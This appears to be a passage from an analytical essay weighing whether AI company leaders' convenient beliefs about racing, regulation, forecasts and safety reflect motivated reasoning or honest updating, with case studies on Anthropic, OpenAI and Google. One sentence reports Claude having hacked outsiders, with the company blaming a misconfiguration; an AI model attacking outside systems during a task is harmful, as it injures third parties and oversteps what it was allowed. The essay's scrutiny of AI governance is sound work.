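Amodei's reply defending his strategy came out of a dispute about legislation. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, explained that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language, and that some of its newer ideas, including those in Amodei's recent essay on pacing the frontier, were not ready to be written as law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people who circulate a bill are telling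 Congress what they want. He thought the bill might be no better than having no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who scrutinizes AI companies, then asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine of its actions from the past year. Several concerned speed: deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude taking the lead in 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Others concerned rules, including the revised RSP, a weaker compliance document that placed no binding limits on the company's internal use of its models, and the draft bill. He also cited the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, since partly withdrawn, in which the company blamed a misconfiguration after Claude had hacked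 outsiders.

Amodei thanked Calvin and accepted that some of these were mistakes. He thought the letter, the comment and the draft bill could have been handled better. He defended the changes to the rules as necessary flexibility, and the items about speed as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. His main answer was his own list of things that had helped safety and cost Anthropic a lot commercially, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's list.

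Some of his examples hold up better than others.

| Amodei's example | What supports the claim of a high cost | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | Amodei describes it as politically dangerous at the time | The law requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic already did; its later draft bill would have overridden much state law |
| Strict filters against biological weapons | They block some legitimate users as well as dangerous ones | In February 2026 Anthropic put the cost of its safeguards at this level at "reasonable" |
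| The dispute with the Pentagon | The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk | Little; the cost was large and public |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and supporting limits on chip exports | It gives up revenue | The export limits also hold back Chinese competitors |

The entry on biological weapons is less damning than it looks, because Anthropic may have tightened its filters after February. Amodei also mentioned the delayed release of Mythos, one of the company's most powerful models, and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public-benefit fund. He acknowledged that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for every item.

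Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, and he does not think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public cannot see. A forced choice is little evidence of what a company values, so his point makes the list weaker evidence, though not worthless. Overall, he thinks a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

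The list is fairly good evidence against a charge of insincerity, since people who cared only about money would probably have avoided a fight with the Pentagon. It helps less with Calvin's question, because leaders who make sacrifices in one area can still take too much risk in another.

### Whether the company acts on its leaders' view of the danger

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he noted that the heads of AI companies admit a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. Their excuse for building them is that they cannot stop the race and will act more safely than their competitors. Soares was unsure whether this could ever make building such machines moral, but he was sure that anyone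 who accepts the excuse also takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary.

Soares thinks Anthropic is failing in that duty and being evasive about the danger. In a television interview in September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei talked instead about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned over safety, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

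An evasive answer two months before a share sale looks like strategic speech, but it is weak evidence of how Amodei reasons. The company did state the danger plainly in its prospectus, where it had a legal reason to be frank.

Soares and Amodei disagree most about how much the circumstances can change. Supporting state laws and setting a good example may be about as much as one company can do if the race can hardly be changed, but those efforts look small beside the danger if companies and governments could agree to slow down. Amodei moved some way towards Soares's view in his essay on pacing, since calling for a slower race makes little sense if nobody can slow it.

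Zarkesh offers a sharper test than comparing lists. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be at Anthropic for any decision that risked falling behind. A leader who had reasoned fairly to the view that the company's position at the frontier matters would still give it up if the danger were great enough, but one who was protecting that position would find a reason to keep it each time. In most of Amodei's examples, Anthropic lost money, customers or political goodwill, all of which it could lose and still remain at the frontier.

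Zarkesh also admits that he did not see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. He writes that it was deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. His testimony is useful because he knew the company from inside, but having given up his job there, he has his own reasons to believe that leaving was right. Still, he considers Amodei sincere, and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recently delaying its next major training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. In early December 2026, Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of the next model for safety reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

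These delays count for more than most of the earlier examples because they use up time in the race. CA23 estimates that Anthropic is unlikely to gain even a month's lead to spend on safety work. If that is right, any delay could put the company behind, and its leaders would then have to decide whether to stick to the delay.

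## How well each explanation fits the AI company leaders

Each of the four explanations of a convenient belief leads one to expect something different from a leader's record.

| Evidence | Motivated reasoning | Honest updating | Strategic speech | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The view changes after the leader's interests change | The view changes after the evidence changes, sometimes against the leader's interests | Statements change with the audience | The view is older than the job |
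| Private records | They match public statements, but the reasons are one-sided | They match public statements and include doubts | They contradict public statements | They match public statements, as do records from before the job |
| Unwelcome evidence | The leader checks it harder than welcome evidence | The leader checks both equally hard | The leader accepts it in private and plays it down in public | The leader checks whatever contradicts the old view |
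| Costly actions | The leader accepts costs, but not the loss of what they most want to keep | The leader accepts whatever costs the belief implies | The leader avoids costs unless they buy goodwill | The leader accepts costs that the old view implies |
| Informed people with no stake | Few share the view | Many share the view | Many share the leader's private view | They disagree, and the leaders come from one side |

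These patterns are less clear-cut in practice, since an honest person may also examine a surprising result more closely. The record on OpenAI and Anthropic is also limited in places.

| Evidence | What the record contains | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | OpenAI's founders discussed the cost of computers before any published talk of getting rich, but Altman's overhang argument disappeared once it counted against buying chips | Honest updating in the first case, motivated reasoning or strategic speech in the second |
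| Private records | One founder's journal, which shows an interest in money and a worry about misleading Musk | Some strategic speech |
| Unwelcome evidence | Almost nothing that outsiders can compare | Nothing |
| Costly actions | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its delays to new models | Any explanation except pure strategic speech |
| Informed people with no stake | Many expected slower progress than the leaders did, then moved towards them; they remain divided about safety | Honest updating about speed, nothing clear about safety |

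The missing evidence would be the most useful for telling motivated reasoning from honest updating. AI companies produce it whenever they test their own models, because staff have to judge both tests that clear a model and tests that raise concerns. Leaders' investments can't replace it because, like the bankers' homes, they could show only that a belief is sincere.

Selection probably matters more than the second table suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that the people who truly understood the threat from superintelligence did not start AI companies, and that those who did had convinced themselves it would be fine. On this account, selection and motivated reasoning work together, because the people who become leaders have already persuaded themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of the leaders beforehand, but they also campaign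 against building superintelligence, and they offer much of their account as a guess.

### What a convenient belief proves

Suppose, for illustration, that a motivated leader would hold the convenient view with probability 0.9 and an unbiased leader would hold it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so an observer who starts with even odds that a leader is motivated should move to odds of 1.8 to 1, or about 64 per cent, after learning that the leader holds the convenient view.

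Even that is generous, because it leaves out two of the explanations. Suppose instead that the observer gives each of the four a 25 per cent chance of being the main one, and that strategic speakers and leaders chosen for their views would also express the convenient view with probability 0.9. The chance of motivated reasoning then rises to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.28

The probability of honest updating falls to 16 per cent. The observer has learned that the leader's view is probably related to the leader's interests, but almost nothing about how.

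An inconvenient view is more informative than a convenient one. With the first pair of numbers, a motivated leader would hold it with probability 0.1 and an unbiased one with probability 0.5, so it would lower the probability that a leader is motivated from 50 to 17 per cent. It would take three separate convenient views to outweigh it.

Critics of AI companies often list many convenient views that a leader holds, but these views are rarely independent. A leader who has concluded that the company must stay at the frontier will also conclude that it needs more chips, more investors and fewer rules that could force it to stop. If those conclusions follow automatically from the first, all of them together provide about as much evidence of motivated reasoning as one. Five independent views would raise the probability from 50 to 95 per cent, if each multiplied the odds by 1.8 (1.8⁵ is about 19).

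There would be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning if a leader wrote down in advance which test result would make the company stop, got that result, and then found fault with the test. The evidence would also be stronger if a leader's conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of AI researchers now often saying that China will build superintelligence if they do not, an argument people did not make when OpenAI began in 2015. But Chinese companies were much weaker competitors then, so this argument may have become more persuasive since.

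### Whether the warnings are convenient too

Some critics think the leaders' warnings are good for business. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which may attract investors. A company that calls for regulation may also get to help write it. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* makes this case about a policy plan that Amodei published in June 2026, not long after news that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion. He proposed technical testing, audits, and a government power to block models it considers too risky. The article argues that Amodei acts as if he had special knowledge of how to regulate his company, but that he wants to write his own rules, as every chief executive does.

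The usual reply is that several leaders voiced these fears before they had a company to promote. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk warned about AI for years before he started his own AI company, xAI, although he had helped to found OpenAI by then. His explanation for joining the race does little to promote xAI. In June 2025 he said that it was happening with or without him, that he would "rather be a participant", and that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

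These early statements could not have been meant to promote an existing product, but the speakers may have had other motives. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. But they do not think the speakers were simply lying. Before founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone who felt the truth of the first half could have added the second. They think many leaders accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting to die.

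A belief like that falls between honest conviction and strategic speech, and it could explain why some leaders' actions seem mild compared with their words. But a flippant remark is weak evidence of what someone feels, since people also joke about things that frighten them.

If warnings were a good way to sell AI, most of the industry would probably give them. But Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft are trying to spread a more positive message. Altman's tone also became more hopeful as OpenAI grew, and by late 2023 he was saying he did not expect humanity to go extinct. This suggests that warnings become less useful to a company as it grows, though they might still help a smaller one that wants to be known as the careful choice.

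The warnings have also exposed Amodei to political attacks. In September 2026 a memo circulating in the White House portrayed him as a founder of a movement that had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The next month, a Republican senator asked how he could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that he said might kill them (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Both attacks came while Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public, when a purely strategic speaker would have had good reason to talk about curing diseases instead. However, investors still valued the company very highly, and a sudden change of tone after years of warnings might have upset the employees who had joined because of them.

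The critics have a stronger case about regulation than about fear. Amodei can sincerely fear AI and still think the wisest rules are ones that Anthropic can easily accept. Testing this would require checking which companies each proposal would burden most. A government power to block dangerous models, for example, would presumably burden Anthropic as much as any other company.

### Forecasts as a test of accuracy

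Predictions of rapid progress are also convenient. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) published a report that such predictions helped justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. Altman had just written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Amodei had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. An observer who discounted the leaders' predictions because of their interests would have sided with the academics and expected slow progress.

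In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who heard "six months" from them and assumed six to 18 would have done pretty well. AI experts underestimated progress. The general public did worse, as did superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

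Some of the forecasts were badly wrong. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted it.

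Other sources also show forecasters underestimating AI progress, with some exceptions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. But the forecasters Epoch AI surveyed about 2025 did well, badly underestimating progress on only one test. Their median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7.

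The leaders also made mistakes, usually by expecting things too soon. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Seven months later, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted that the prediction had come true even at Anthropic.

A wish for fast progress would produce an error in that direction, but people who were not selling AI made it as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario written by independent forecasters, predicted even faster progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that reality had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists,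 economists and policy specialists, so working in the industry does not seem to predict what people expect. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups, surveyed again in spring 2026, expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, so the evidence had moved people without a company to promote towards the leaders' view.

So a convenient belief can be accurate, and more accurate than the beliefs of people with less to gain. But accurate predictions don't prove that the leaders reasoned fairly, because they could see unreleased models and could help make their predictions come true by raising money and buying chips. There is also a selection effect, because if progress had stalled in 2020, the people who had bet on it would not be running the world's most valuable AI companies, and nobody would be evaluating their forecasts.

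The leaders' record on speed is much weaker evidence about their judgment on safety. A forecast about a benchmark comes true or fails within months, but the belief that a company can control a superintelligence may not be tested until someone builds one. Until then, a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the leaders' view. Suppose that one leader puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 2 per cent and a critic puts it at 20. If the year passes without one, the likelihood ratio in the leader's favour is 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who began the year thinking the two equally likely to be right would then give the leader only a 55 per cent chance. If AI advances as fast as the leaders expect, there will also be less time to test their beliefs about safety.

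Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the standard for bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. They think figures like Amodei's sound like the estimates of a first-time builder who cannot deny the risk but doesn't want to worry anyone. The senator who wrote to Amodei cited the 25 per cent figure as an example of causing panic. Nobody has a track record that shows which of them is closer to the truth.

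### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The promise suited the company at the time. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees had signed a petition against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and that dozens had resigned.

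Google dropped the promise on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025). Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, but did not mention dropping the promise. TechCentral's *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) accused the company of presenting the change as inevitable progress.

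When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the announcement's two signatories, obtained a pledge that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. Asked in April 2025 whether he had compromised, he said that he did not think so, that the world had become much more dangerous, and that "Nothing's changed about our principles" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He also said that powerful models were now widely available and that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons (Axios, 2025, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*).

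Some of this is fair. The world had changed since 2018, and someone with no shares in Google could have decided that democracies needed its help. Under the 2018 principles, staff also had to weigh benefits against risks and consider whether a technology was generally available. But the ban on weapons was separate from that weighing, and Google removed it, so something does seem to have changed. Hassabis's main examples of what Google could now offer were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks. The 2018 principles explicitly allowed work with the military on cybersecurity, and they do not seem to rule out defending people against disease. He may have had other uses in mind, but the ones he named did not require dropping the ban.

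Google's stated reason for dropping its promise did not require dropping it. That is stronger evidence than the convenience of the decision, and it fits motivated reasoning and strategic speech better than honest updating. Selection explains little here, because Pichai announced the promise and was still in charge when Google dropped it. Google has not taken every opportunity since. In February 2026 it reportedly withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms after an internal ethics review. About two months later, it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

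OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened a self-imposed limit after it became a disadvantage. Their leaders differ a great deal in temperament and in how much they say they fear AI, which suggests that the similarity comes from pressures all three companies faced, such as the cost of computers, competition and politics. It is less clear whether those pressures gave the leaders good reasons to loosen the limits or made them want to find such reasons. Honest updating should sometimes lead to tighter limits too, and Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms shows that a company could respond differently to similar pressure. The comparison is also skewed because dropped promises get more news coverage than promises that companies quietly keep.

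### Motives and truth

Even if an observer could prove that Amodei wanted to believe in building at the frontier, and that this wish had affected his reasoning, the argument for doing so could still be correct. Whether rivals would have built the same systems without Anthropic doesn't depend on what its chief executive hoped.

The proof would change how much evidence his word provides. Suppose that he would endorse the argument with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. His endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so an observer who gave the argument a 40 per cent chance before hearing him should give it 41 per cent afterwards. Lowering the figure to 20 per cent because he is biased would be a mistake, since someone who would endorse the argument whether or not it were true provides almost no evidence in either direction.

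His motives therefore matter most for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as what an unreleased model can do or how carefully the company weighed a risk, and much less for claims anyone can check, such as whether rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy. The same goes for the critics, some of whom have built careers on the danger of AI or given up well-paid jobs because of it. Even if Helen Ward's engineers proved she had fooled herself about the fan, they would still have to repeat the test to find out whether the cells were flawed.
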